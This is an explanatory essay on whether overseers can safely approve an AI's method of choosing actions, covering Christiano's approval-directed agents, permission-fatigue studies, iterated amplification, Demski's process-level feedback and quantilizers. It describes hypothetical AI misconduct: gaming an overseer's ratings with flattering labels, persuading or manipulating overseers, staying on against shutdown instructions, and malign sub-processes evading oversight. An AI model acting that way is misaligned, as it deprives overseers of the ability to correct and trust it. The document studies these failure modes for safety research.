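# Recursive approval: can an overseer safely approve an AI's method of choosing actions as well as the actions?

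## What does it mean to approve an AI's method as well as its actions?

In AI safety research, an overseer is a person, sometimes working with AI assistants, who decides what an AI system may do. In action-level approval, the overseer judges one action at a time. In method-level approval, the overseer judges the procedure the system uses to choose its actions, and treats the actions it produces as justified. Approval becomes recursive when it covers both the system's actions and how it chooses them, and perhaps also how it reasons about choosing.

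Suppose a company has an AI called Arthur to maintain its servers, and an employee called Hugh oversees it. "Install update 4,512 tonight" is an action, which Hugh can approve or reject. "Install any update whose chance of failure Arthur estimates at under 1%" is a method. After Hugh approves the method once, Arthur decides whether to install update 4,512 without him, using an estimate that Hugh has not checked.

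### Hugh, Arthur and the highest rating

The two names come from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want). He introduced them in December 2014, in an essay that survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Arbital being a wiki that carried much early writing on the subject. Christiano's Arthur estimates, for each action open to it, the rating Hugh would give if he considered that action at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If R(a) stands for the rating Hugh would arrive at for action a, Arthur's choice is

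a* = argmax E[R(a)],

where the maximum runs over the available actions and the expectation over Arthur's uncertainty about what Hugh would say. An AI that chooses in this way is an approval-directed agent.

Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate an action on a scale from 0 to 1 if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Hugh usually doesn't rate any actions himself.

Designers give a goal-directed agent an outcome to bring about, such as the fewest possible minutes of server downtime, and it takes whatever action it expects to serve that end best, whether or not anyone would have liked the action. If Hugh orders a reboot that takes the server down for four minutes, such an agent has a reason to delay it. An approval-directed Arthur has a reason to delay only if it predicts that Hugh, on reflection, would favour the delay. Christiano works through a similar case in a later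 Arbital essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, in which an AI has firm instructions to switch off but calculates that it could serve its users better by staying on. The AI switches off if its users would rate that action more highly than staying on.

The two designs also place different demands on the overseer. Hugh would have to become far wiser than anyone now is to judge whole futures, but Christiano argues that he needs to know only what the AI knows to judge an action. In Christiano's example, a diamond is in one of two boxes, and Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the evidence Arthur has. Likewise, nobody can know tonight whether update 4,512 will fail, but Hugh can say whether installing it is sensible given the vendor's notes and the test results. To do so, he must have seen everything relevant that Arthur has seen, which is a demanding condition.

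Christiano expected mistakes in this design to be mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, he gets a listless Arthur, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the error from the people who might correct it. According to Christiano's comments on a further essay on Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, objected that a system that predicts humans might conclude that they approve of whatever maximizes some quantity, get the quantity slightly wrong, and do something irreversible as a result. Christiano replied that a human would find such a prediction comically bad, and that a capable predictor should at least notice its own uncertainty. They disagreed about how reliable predictions of approval are in unfamiliar cases, and neither had a trained system to use as evidence.

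Arthur's choices also depend heavily on how Hugh rates them. In Christiano's example, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. It puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best option and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggests two fixes. Hugh can rate by what was best given Arthur's information, so that crossing scores well only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe, or he can make the rating reflect the size of the loss. If he rates a collapse at, say, −1,000, the expected rating of crossing drops to about −9 and Arthur stays off the bridge. The rule for server updates has the same flaw. Its 1% threshold ignores how much harm a failure would do, so it is the same for the machine that runs the office printers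 as for the one that holds the payroll.

### Why approving single actions is not enough

The most obvious problem is volume. If Arthur proposes 5,000 updates a year and Hugh spends ten minutes on each, he spends over 800 hours on updates alone, nearly half his working year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as settled that humans cannot approve each action once agents carry out long, complex chains of actions.

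People who are asked to approve each step tend to stop checking the requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the prompts in which it asks permission for a single step. Most of those steps are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. In an experiment for the company, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check, and the testers had none of their own files at stake, so the absolute rates may make the check look better by comparison. The decline over a session is harder to explain this way,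 and it is what one would expect if the number of requests itself wears down judgement.

Even a careful reviewer may not see what he is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command is one short, familiar line, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Action and method are already hard to separate in a case like this, because what Hugh believes is a single step is a set of instructions he has not read.

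The other limit is ability. Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, so its decisions are limited by whichever of the two is less able. An approval-directed chess program plays the moves Hugh would think good, which are not always good. If update 4,512 repairs a flaw that only Arthur can detect, and Hugh would see no need for the update even after long thought, then Arthur predicts a low rating and the flaw remains.

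Approving an AI's method could ease both limits. One judgement on a rule covers thousands of updates. To address the limit on ability, Christiano suggests in his first Arbital essay that Hugh might rate a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, and let those choices determine the final move. Hugh might be able to judge each small choice even when he couldn't judge the final move, and a system that makes billions of such choices could become much smarter than he is. Christiano says that an agent built from parts Hugh oversees may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and he considers this an advantage.

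Approval-direction is already a method. When Hugh switches Arthur on, he accepts a general procedure, "do what you predict I would rate highest", which frees him from rating things himself. Christiano describes Hugh on the beach while many Arthurs work. This saves Hugh labour only because he approved Arthur's predictions of him in advance.

In the server example, suppose 5,000 updates a year pass the 1% test. If Arthur's estimates are accurate, the company should expect fewer than 50 failures. If the true chances are five times what Arthur estimates, it could have close to 250, even with the same rule and Hugh's approval. Hugh agreed to a threshold, but the decision about each update depends on Arthur's estimate, which Hugh's approval did nothing to improve.

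### An action, a plan, a standing rule

An overseer may face three quite different requests.

The narrowest kind of approval covers a single action, such as tonight's update. Hugh can examine the details, and if he is wrong, the damage is limited to one mistake.

A plan combines many actions that serve one piece of work. For example, an AI might plan to move the traffic off forty servers on Saturday, install all outstanding updates, and bring the servers back before Monday. Hugh sees the order and purpose of the steps, which he would miss if he reviewed them one by one, but he sees less of each step. Users do seem to give plans more attention than single steps. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents to them, against 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap may come from users changing their minds about what they want when they see a plan, so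 a rejected plan need not be dangerous.

The broadest request is for approval of a standing rule, or a way of reasoning, that will govern cases nobody has yet seen. Commercial tools already offer simple versions. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish one-time approval from permission that lasts for a session or longer. The study also draws attention to refusals, which can forbid a single action ("you may not read my password file") or a whole approach ("attempt nothing that would need my password"). An agent given only the first kind of refusal can look for another way to get access.

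People who can approve a method in advance may still prefer to decide case by case. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action individually. A second relied on an automated reviewer that passed doubtful cases to them. The third wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person, but the people who wrote them stopped about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who decided on each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions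 still came back to them one at a time, and they approved the actions they were asked about more often than the other groups did. The study is small, and Yan added people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison. It does suggest that standing rules reduce users' work only when users are willing to choose "allow" or "never" instead of "ask".

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly anything. The company has since made an automated check the default for most individual and team accounts. This check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the paid testers. A user who accepts the default still decides some actions, because Claude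 may ask for a go-ahead after a block and the tool returns to manual prompts after repeated blocks. For all other actions, the user has approved the method of approving them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and a good part of Arthur's job consists of such changes.

Arthur's standing 1% rule includes a piece of reasoning. Hugh can read the rule in a second, but the reasoning that turns test logs and vendor notes into "0.8%" is much harder to inspect, and an overseer who approves the rule has usually approved the reasoning too. In his Arbital essay on "act-based" agents, his broader term for AIs that follow people's short-term preferences, Christiano described the possibilities as a scale. A person can have preferences about a chess move, about its consequences, about the result of the game and what that result leads to,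 or, in the other direction, about particular steps in the thinking that produces the move. Christiano said he did not know where on the scale errors begin to matter most.

### How approval enters training

One of the two training methods that recur in the debate is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from an AI, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Developers then train the AI to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

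In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to several copies of the current AI. A new AI then learns to produce the answer of this team, the person and the copies, directly. Copies of the new AI join the person in the next round, so the team and the AI it trains improve together.

The reward model does roughly the job of Arthur's estimate of Hugh. Developers use one because human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes. But the comparisons that train it record what people did prefer, which may not match what Hugh would conclude after thinking at length. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, describes these comparisons as noisy signs of an underlying preference that nobody observes directly.

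Iterated amplification addresses the limit on Hugh's ability by giving him help. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the security of a large computer network as an example of a task that no single human can understand well enough to judge. Their experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written program, rather than a person, split each problem into parts. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, which shows that iterated amplification can work when a good way of splitting the problem exists. The experiments could not show whether people can split up real work in this way, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists which tasks allow it as an open question.

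### The question in two parts

The first part is whether approving a method means approving the actions it selects, and vice versa. Hugh may approve the 1% rule and still object, if asked, to the update it selects for the payroll server on the night before payday. He may also review two hundred updates and approve every one without ever learning that Arthur picked them by installing whatever the vendor marked urgent, a method that would fail if an intruder took over the vendor's account. Under Christiano's own proposal, internal approval-direction, Arthur would also take each step of reasoning because Hugh would approve of it. Someone then has to explain what justifies Hugh's approval of those steps.

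The second part is whether Arthur could obtain approval by persuasion. Hugh learns about update 4,512 largely from Arthur's description of it, and about the 1% rule largely from Arthur's explanation of how it makes its estimates. If Arthur chooses the description and the explanation for their effect on Hugh, Hugh may approve both the action and the method without good grounds for either.

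## Does an approved method justify its actions, and what justifies the method?

Even when Hugh refuses an update for the payroll server on the night before payday, Arthur may have estimated the risk soundly and applied the approved 1% rule correctly.

Hugh approved the rule by thinking about the updates he expected, few of which involved a deadline. In effect, he judged that the rule's choices would be good enough on average across those situations. The rule could still choose very badly in a few of them, and his judgment didn't cover situations that never occurred to him. When he looks at tonight's update, he judges a single choice with the details in front of him.

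These two judgements need not conflict. Hugh may know that he would refuse one in 500 of the updates the rule selects, and keep the rule anyway, because finding those ten a year would mean reading all 5,000. Arthur then has permission to choose those ten, but they are still bad updates. The update before payday may, however, show Hugh something he overlooked, for instance that the rule ignores deadlines. That gives him a reason to change the rule, and until he does, Arthur will make the same choice whenever Hugh isn't looking.

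Moral philosophers have long argued over a similar problem. John Rawls, in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), separated justifying a practice from justifying an act under it. A legislator may defend punishment by its good effects on society, but a judge has to show that the accused broke the law, and may not convict an innocent man to deter others. J. J. C. Smart, in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), called it rule worship to follow a rule when you know that breaking it would do more good. Rawls's argument works best where the act could not exist without the practice, as with making a promise. People updated servers long before anyone wrote a 1% rule, so the rule is closer to what Rawls called a summary of past decisions, and he accepted that people may reconsider such a rule in a particular case. On this view, Hugh's approval of the rule is a good reason to let an update through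 when he has no time to look at it, but not once he has looked and found it bad.

Approving a method makes the most sense when Hugh can judge a tool but can't do its work. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, gave an example in a discussion of *Policy Alignment*, his sketch of an alternative to having an AI infer human values. An AI has a subroutine that solves hard planning problems. The AI's user can state the day's management problems formally, and trusts the subroutine not to solve them by causing trouble elsewhere. The AI therefore uses the subroutine and gives the user the answers. If the user expected the subroutine to exploit gaps in the problem statement, the AI would not use it. Demski admitted this was not fully satisfactory, because people may easily be mistaken about which subroutines to trust.

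### Approved steps that add up to something else

An overseer can also approve every action in a series that he would reject as a whole. On Monday Arthur asks to copy the payroll records to a test machine so that it can try out an update safely. On Tuesday it asks to let the vendor's engineer log in to the test machine to investigate a fault. On Wednesday it asks to delete old access logs because the disk is nearly full. Hugh has a sensible reason to approve each request, but together they expose the company's salaries to an outsider and destroy the record of who read them, even if Arthur has no bad intent.

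Small errors also accumulate. If each of Hugh's approvals has a 1% chance of being a mistake, independently of the others, a task of 100 steps has a 37% chance of containing no mistakes (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Most mistakes may be harmless, but Hugh can't tell which ones by looking at each step separately.

Christiano welcomes the subtlety of an agent made of approved parts, but that subtlety means Hugh can no longer check the agent by looking at its decisions. He has to infer its quality from the quality of its parts, and in the payroll example that inference fails.

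In the wiki notes *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice records a partial defence of Christiano's position. Arthur searches over single actions and never looks for a harmful sequence, so one can arise only if each action in it earns high approval on its own. IssaRice points out that this depends on what counts as one action, since Christiano sometimes treats something as broad as "help me stay in control" as a single action. In a comment on his essay, Christiano suggested making actions too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. That makes a single disastrous approval less likely, but it also increases the number of steps that have to fit together. The defence also does not address sequences that turn out badly by accident, as the three payroll requests did.

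### One mistake, ten thousand times

Approving a method has another weakness, which is easiest to see with numbers. Arthur's updates amount to about 10,000 proposed actions in two years. If 1% of them are bad, and Hugh reviews every action and catches 90% of the bad ones, he misses 10 on average. As long as his errors are independent, the number will stay fairly close to 10, with less than a 0.2% chance that he misses more than 20.

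Now suppose that Hugh approves the method instead. There is a 2% chance that it has a flaw he has overlooked, and such a flaw spoils 20% of the actions. To keep things simple, a sound method spoils none. The expected number of failures is

0.02 × 0.20 × 10,000 = 40,

four times as many as under single review. Yet hardly any company would see 40 failures. Out of fifty companies that did this, about 49 would see none and one would see around 2,000. The 49 might conclude that approving methods is safer than reading everything, and their experience would mislead them, because the one bad case accounts for the entire cost. For the two approaches to come out equal on average, the chance of a flaw would have to be 0.5%.

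The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that Hugh catches 90% of bad actions. If he did no better than Anthropic's paid testers, whose refusal rate was 13.6%, he would approve 86 bad actions, more than double the method's expected failures. His mistakes may also share a cause. If he trusts anything with the vendor's signature, he will approve every bad update that has one. He is then following a flawed method of his own, even though he decides one action at a time.

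Hugh can also approve the method and still look at a sample of what it produces. Christiano describes such a system in Arbital's *In defense of maximization*. Most actions go ahead without any human involvement, the overseer reviews a small fraction before they happen, and the AI chooses every action for the approval it would get if the overseer did review it. Say that Hugh draws 20 proposed actions at random before he lets the method run, and recognises a spoiled one 90% of the time. A flaw that spoils 20% of the actions shows up in any one check with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The chance that it escapes all twenty is

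(1 − 0.18)²⁰ ≈ 0.019,

or about 2%. At ten minutes each, the checks take a little over three hours. If Hugh rejects the method as soon as one check fails, expected failures drop from 40 to less than 1, which is better than he would do by reading all 10,000 actions.

Random checks work here only because the flaw is common. Suppose it shows in one action in 10,000, and that action wipes the payroll. Twenty random checks would then miss it about 99.8% of the time. Hugh could bring the chance of a miss below 2% with some 43,000 checks, but that would take nearly nine years of updates. He would do better to check the cases that could do the most damage. Christiano recommends something similar in his first essay on Arbital: where the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him in person, even if Arthur already knows what he wants. Arthur will then also ask when it wrongly believes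 it knows.

### Approval on the inside

All of these calculations depend on the 2% figure, which Hugh has to get from somewhere. Perhaps he compared Arthur's estimates for last year's updates with what happened and found a good match. He was then using a method for assessing methods, which is to trust an estimator whose past estimates were accurate. That method fails if next year's updates are unlike last year's, or if Arthur supplied the list of outcomes. Hugh may have grounds for relying on it, such as his experience with other software, but relying on that experience is also a method. Let M₀ be Arthur's way of choosing actions, M₁ Hugh's way of assessing M₀, and M₂ Hugh's way of assessing M₁. His approval at each stage depends on the next, and the series has no obvious end.

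Christiano came to this regress by considering Arthur's internal decisions. To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur must decide which logs to read and which calculations to run. If it runs a calculation because the result will improve its prediction, it is internally pursuing the goal of accurate prediction, even though the design was meant to do without goals. To avoid this, Christiano proposes internal approval-direction, in which Arthur runs the calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to run it highly.

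Christiano also claims that internal approval-direction would keep Arthur from exploiting Hugh's mistakes. Hugh will sometimes rate an action too highly because he doesn't understand it. Suppose he gives high marks to anything labeled "security fix". An agent that searches for the highest predicted rating will discover this and put the label on everything. An internally approval-directed Arthur would first have to decide to look for labels that please Hugh. Hugh would rate that decision badly, so Arthur never looks. Exploiting such an error, Christiano writes, does not lead to approval "for approved reasons".

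Steps that each maximize some quantity X lead to behaviour that maximizes X. Christiano says that steps Hugh rates highly will likewise lead to behaviour he approves of, as long as his ratings are consistent with one another. People's ratings often aren't. Suppose Arthur tests every update for an hour and asks Hugh whether it may cut the test by one minute. Hugh agrees because he thinks one minute can hardly matter. He agrees again at 59 minutes, and at 58, for the same reason. After sixty approvals there is no test left, though Hugh would never have agreed to remove it all at once.

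In *Abstract approval-direction*, also on Arbital, Christiano describes two ways to build the inner steps. Arthur can choose every inner step for its effect on R(a), Hugh's rating of the final action, or each inner decision i can have its own measure, Rᵢ, for ranking the options. Christiano prefers separate measures where designers can manage them, and his claim about Hugh's errors seems to depend on them. If Arthur chooses inner steps for their effect on the final rating, then searching for flattering labels counts as a good step whenever Hugh's rating has a flaw that the search can find. The search can be rated poorly only if it has a separate measure.

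Keeping the measures separate may be hard. Backpropagation adjusts each number inside a neural network according to its effect on the final error. Christiano treats it as a simple rule of thumb for linking the inner measures to the final one. If such rules are too crude, he says, the designer may end up with a system whose parts all serve R(a). Developers train nearly all large AI models by backpropagation, so this worry applies to ordinary practice.

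Christiano did not find even that outcome alarming. He argued that poor internal reasoning could hardly produce a bad action, because the bad action would get a bad score. He thought of one exception, a kind of extortion in which an outsider pressures the AI's memory-management unit into forgetting a critical fact, but he gave it little weight. However, his argument assumes that Hugh scores the final action correctly, and if Hugh reliably did that, Arthur would have no errors to exploit.

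Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, gave a different reason to supervise the inner steps. A system that predicts human plans well must be a capable planner, and without supervision it may plan in ways that nobody understands. She imagined a system that is very good at planning towards an objective but mediocre at inferring which objective people have. It predicts plans well during training but later occasionally produces a plan for the wrong objective. Hugh might catch the fault if he could rate the step in which the system infers the objective, but would have little chance of catching it from a record of good predictions.

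### "Turtles all the way down?"

Christiano's heading for this regress refers to the old joke about a world that rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on. To work out whether Hugh would approve of moving a number from one register (a small store inside a processor) to another, Arthur has to do a computation that itself moves numbers between registers. If every move needed approval first, Arthur could never begin.

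He answers that the lowest steps run because they are the next instruction in the program. A little higher up, Arthur follows simple rules of thumb without thinking about Hugh or his approval. Someone chose those rules, or Arthur learned them, because they tend to produce approved behaviour. Likewise, a goal-directed chess program moves a number between registers because that is the next instruction, not because it has calculated that this will help it win.

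Christiano uses an example from his own programming to illustrate how approval could guide even low-level decisions in a program. He had written a function that used a simple rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation, and the rule performed poorly. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his labels. The model would then choose between the methods, or request more labels when it was unsure. His approval would guide this choice, and everything below it in the program would be ordinary code.

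This explains how Arthur can get started, but it doesn't give Hugh a reason to accept the most basic rules. Hugh knows that Arthur takes a step because it is in the program, but whether it belongs there depends on how the programmer chose it. The programmer used a method for that choice too, so the regress has moved from the running machine to its design.

The answer is weaker still for systems that nobody designed step by step. In the same essay Christiano worried about "black box search", in which developers try out many possible agents and keep the ones that behave well. He wrote that an agent that earned high approval in the tests might not do so in general, just as people don't reliably maximize their number of offspring. At the time he thought developers were unlikely to build AI this way. In a later note he withdrew that section's conclusions and said that approval-directed agents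 could probably come out of such a search, or out of gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of a network's numbers that developers now use to train their models. If so, no programmer wrote the rules at the bottom, so Hugh can't ask one why they are there.

An early commenter on the essay wrote that each level can solve the problem for the level above, but then has the same problem itself. Christiano replied that this causes trouble only if a goal-directed level lies beneath the lowest approval-directed one. He thought approval should reach down as far as it makes sense, with only rules of thumb and algorithms below that. Years later, another commenter could not see how internal approval-direction would avoid errors in Hugh's ratings rather than move them down a level.

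The "security fix" example shows how that could happen. Hugh would reject a step called "find labels that please Hugh". He might well approve "find the features that best predict a high rating", which sounds sensible because Arthur's job is to predict ratings. Arthur would then learn about the label anyway. Christiano's claim holds if Hugh judges steps of reasoning more reliably than actions. That may be true of some steps, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

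Christiano replied that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that generates the options, which is what iterated amplification aims to achieve. He conceded that even a stupid process will find actions that Hugh misjudges if it searches far enough. He also said that internal approval was not really relevant to "prosaic AGI", a general AI built with roughly existing methods. This is a large concession, because it means that internal approval's protection against exploited errors has no use in the systems developers are most likely to build.

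Another commenter said that having Hugh approve Arthur's strategy before Arthur uses it leads to a bootstrapping problem, because Arthur needs an approved way of finding out what Hugh approves of, and it can't have one until it has found out. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* contains Christiano's most direct attempt at a solution. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then oversee another that is slightly smarter still, until the limit is set by the available technology rather than the overseer. Hugh only has to judge a small improvement on the last method, never a method far above his own level. But errors may build up. If every handover has a 1% chance of introducing a flaw that later overseers inherit, the chance of at least one such flaw in twenty handovers is about 18%, and an overseer with an inherited flaw may be worse at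 spotting the next.

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who doubts that iterated amplification would work but hopes to save the idea of approval, points out that a person going about his day considers several plans a second, or millions a year. Enough AI labour to be useful would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. The AI would also express its plans in terms of its own model of the world, which people can't read. A trained model therefore has to rate the plans in Hugh's place, and Byrnes asks what happens when its ratings differ from the ones Hugh would give. Inside Arthur, "Hugh would approve of this step" means that the model of Hugh gives the step a high score, so Hugh needs a reason to trust the model.

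Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour on the inside, and he guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. In the comments, he said his largest concern was whether approval-directed behaviour at a low level would add up to approval-directed behaviour at a high level, which he thought might be more brittle than the corresponding process with goals. One likely reason is that parts serving the same goal share a measure of success, while parts that each please Hugh are linked only by his ratings, which may add up no better than the sixty one-minute cuts. IssaRice records a more severe version of the worry. If the best way to predict Hugh involves creating goal-pursuing processes inside Arthur, these might eventually overpower the approval-directed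 layer around them.

### A judge of reasoning whom nobody has judged

Demski encounters the regress when he asks how an AI could learn from process-level feedback, which corrects how the AI reached an answer as well as the answer itself. Arthur has many candidate ways of estimating whether an update will fail. In the simplest arrangement, Hugh examines them one at a time and rejects the bad ones. Each verdict affects only the candidate he examined, so 10,000 candidates require 10,000 examinations.

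The next simplest arrangement has two levels. Hugh labels a few hundred candidates as good or bad reasoning, and a classifier learns from his labels to sort the rest. This saves him nearly all the work. But the classifier also reasons in some way, and Hugh's labels don't cover that reasoning.

Suppose all the good candidates in Hugh's sample happened to consult the test logs, and none of the bad ones did. The classifier may learn that consulting the logs is what makes reasoning good, which fits every label Hugh gave. It would then also pass a candidate that opens the logs, ignores them and copies the vendor's estimate. If Hugh comes across this candidate, he can label it as bad, and the classifier may improve a little. But he can't directly correct the classifier's criterion for good reasoning, because in this design he gives feedback only on ways of estimating failure, not on ways of judging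 them.

Demski also worries that some candidates may be malign rather than just mistaken, meaning they contain a process with aims of its own. He argues that, without evidence to the contrary, the second level will contain malign candidates as often as the first. If 5% of the possible estimators are malign, Hugh should put the chance of a malign classifier at about 5% too, and a malign classifier could approve every malign estimator. Hugh could add a third level to judge the classifier, but that level would start with the same 5% chance of being malign, and nothing would oversee it. Demski observes that the easiest way to build process-level feedback is to have a separate part oversee the rest of the system, which leaves that part without oversight.

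### Where the series can stop

Fixed code is a reasonable place to stop when it can be tested without relying on anybody's approval. For example, engineers can check whether a processor moves a number correctly. Arthur also can't change the code through argument. But fixed code is a poor place to stop for judgements about which evidence matters. In his first essay, Christiano warned against "locking in" a bad choice of this kind, such as poor starting assumptions or a faulty theory of how to make decisions, because the AI might never correct it on its own.

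Most organisations stop at a level that seems good enough, as Anthropic did when it made its automated check the default. In the server example, suppose Hugh adds independent reviews of the method and each catches 90% of the flaws that remain. The chance of a flaw falls from 2% to 0.2% and then to 0.02%, and expected failures fall from 40 to 4 and then to 0.4. Two or three levels would then be enough. But the reviews may not be independent. If a quarter of the possible flaws are of a kind that Hugh and his colleagues all overlook, the chance of a flaw can't fall below 0.5%, and expected failures can't fall below 10, however many reviews he adds. Another level is worth adding only if it can catch flaws that the earlier ones missed.

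Demski would rather have no final level that is beyond correction. He asks for whole-process feedback, meaning that Hugh can correct any part of the system, including the part that receives and applies his corrections. Christiano's Arthur is already somewhat open to correction. It can change its decision procedure, its reasoning and even its overseer if Hugh approves, and it will search for flaws in its own design if he wants it to. Hugh also decides whether Arthur remains approval-directed at all.

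In such a system, later changes can fix any mistake, but they can also undo any correction. A commenter on Christiano's essay objected to letting Arthur accept a new overseer, because a manipulator would then have to convince Hugh only once, which is much easier than influencing every decision Hugh makes. Nobody has corrected anything yet when Hugh switches the system on, so he has to count on noticing flaws before they do serious harm. He will probably notice a flaw that spoils 20% of updates in time, since it would spoil about nineteen in the first week. But he may get no warning of the flaw that wipes the payroll once in 10,000 updates until it does so.

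## Can one system accept correction at every level?

In his research agenda *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski argued for whole-process feedback, which lets Hugh correct any part of the system, and proposed a first design. His *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) repairs that design and then explains why it may be the wrong starting point.

### A teacher who is sometimes wrong

Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, which is what people refer to when they say "should". His main example is language. Children learn English from speech full of mistakes, unreliable corrections from adults, and grammar rules whose exceptions nobody has fully listed. None of these sources defines correct English, yet nearly everyone learns it, and some pupils come to speak it better than their teachers.

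Hugh is a teacher of this kind. He may mark Arthur's estimates more harshly just before lunch. When he writes "weird" beside one, he may mean either unusual or bad. Demski wants a system that treats every correction as evidence that later evidence can outweigh, and that can revise its interpretation of a correction.

The usual way of training doesn't let a system accept correction at every level. Developers choose a loss function, a formula that scores how far the system's output is from what they want, and train the system to lower that score. The formula is only an approximation, and hard optimization tends to find the places where it fails. Developers could have the system learn people's values instead, but then they need a rule for learning values, and under a faulty rule an AI may do best by manipulating the people it learns from. They could have it learn that rule too, but this requires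 a rule for learning rules. Demski thinks each step helps, because people have useful things to teach at each level, but he doesn't expect to find a formula at any level that is safe to optimize fully. Since nobody can teach an unlimited number of levels separately, lessons have to carry over between levels, as a preference for simple explanations does.

Some faults also never show up in the answers. Suppose Arthur believes that Hugh's real wishes are, by definition, whatever Hugh says they are. Arthur can use this belief to predict Hugh's feedback very well, so checking his predictions won't correct it. But the belief also implies that talking Hugh into a new opinion is as good as serving the old one. To remove it, Hugh has to be able to object to the belief itself.

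### Why striking out a bad hypothesis isn't enough

This kind of objection looks easy to make in a Bayesian learner, which gives each hypothesis a probability and adjusts it according to how well the hypothesis predicts the data. If Hugh dislikes a hypothesis, he can set its probability to zero.

Suppose Arthur is considering twenty ways of estimating whether an update will fail, and assigns each way a probability of 5%. Ten of them copy the vendor's estimate, with small variations. Hugh finds one of the ten and removes it because he objects to copying. The other nineteen then share its 5%, so each rises to about 5.3%, including the nine that still copy the vendor's estimate.

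Data about updates would have worked better. The ten copiers make similar predictions, so a failure that the vendor didn't foresee is evidence against all of them. But none of the twenty hypotheses predicts which hypotheses Hugh will reject, so his verdict on one gives the learner no evidence about the rest. Demski finds the same gap in Solomonoff induction, an idealized learner that considers every computer program as a possible explanation and favours short ones. When one program is rejected, others that begin with the same code gain probability, although one might hope they would lose it.

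Arthur therefore needs an explicit and correctable view of what makes reasoning bad. A separate classifier would provide this view, but Hugh could not correct the classifier. A commenter on one of Demski's later posts suggested that a system could log its thoughts and have a component that reads the log and modifies the system, occasionally including the component itself. The commenter thought the component might edit away its own ability to make good corrections, but that this danger could be overcome. In the same discussion, Demski said that the design problem would remain even if people had perfect tools for reading a system's reasoning.

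### A cautious way to choose

Demski builds his system out of quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed as an alternative to AIs that maximize. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of options that people think is safe, though perhaps mediocre. It ranks the options using a value function and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. If q is 10%, Arthur might consider the plans that ordinary system administrators would write, rank them by predicted approval, and pick one at random from the best tenth.

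A quantilizer doesn't take the highest-scoring plan, because the scores may be wrong. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of a maximizer whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. If the most profitable plan crashes the market, a maximizer that finds that plan will choose it. A quantilizer that starts from the plans of ordinary traders probably won't, because few of those plans crash markets.

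Taylor's guarantee follows from the way a quantilizer samples. If an option has probability p in the safe distribution, its probability after selection is p/q if it lies in the top fraction and zero if it doesn't. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If catastrophic options have a total probability of c in the safe distribution, the quantilizer therefore picks one with probability at most

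c/q.

With c at one in a million and q at 10%, the bound is one in 100,000. It holds for any value function, because even the worst one can only rank all the catastrophic options at the top. Taylor's paper states the result for costs in general, showing that the expected cost is at most 1/q times what it would be under the safe distribution. She also proved, as *when to use quantilization* recounts, that quantilizing gets the highest expected score of any rule with the same limit on how much more likely an option may become. The guarantee is useful only if c is small, which a quantilizer cannot check.

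### Systems that choose their successors

In Demski's first design, the initial candidates were judged only by what they later led to. A malign candidate could select innocent-looking successors with subtle bugs and then disappear. Hugh would find nothing to object to in the final population, even though the candidate that caused the harm was no longer in it. If he removed malign candidates at the start, the correction would not generalize, just as it didn't with the twenty estimators.

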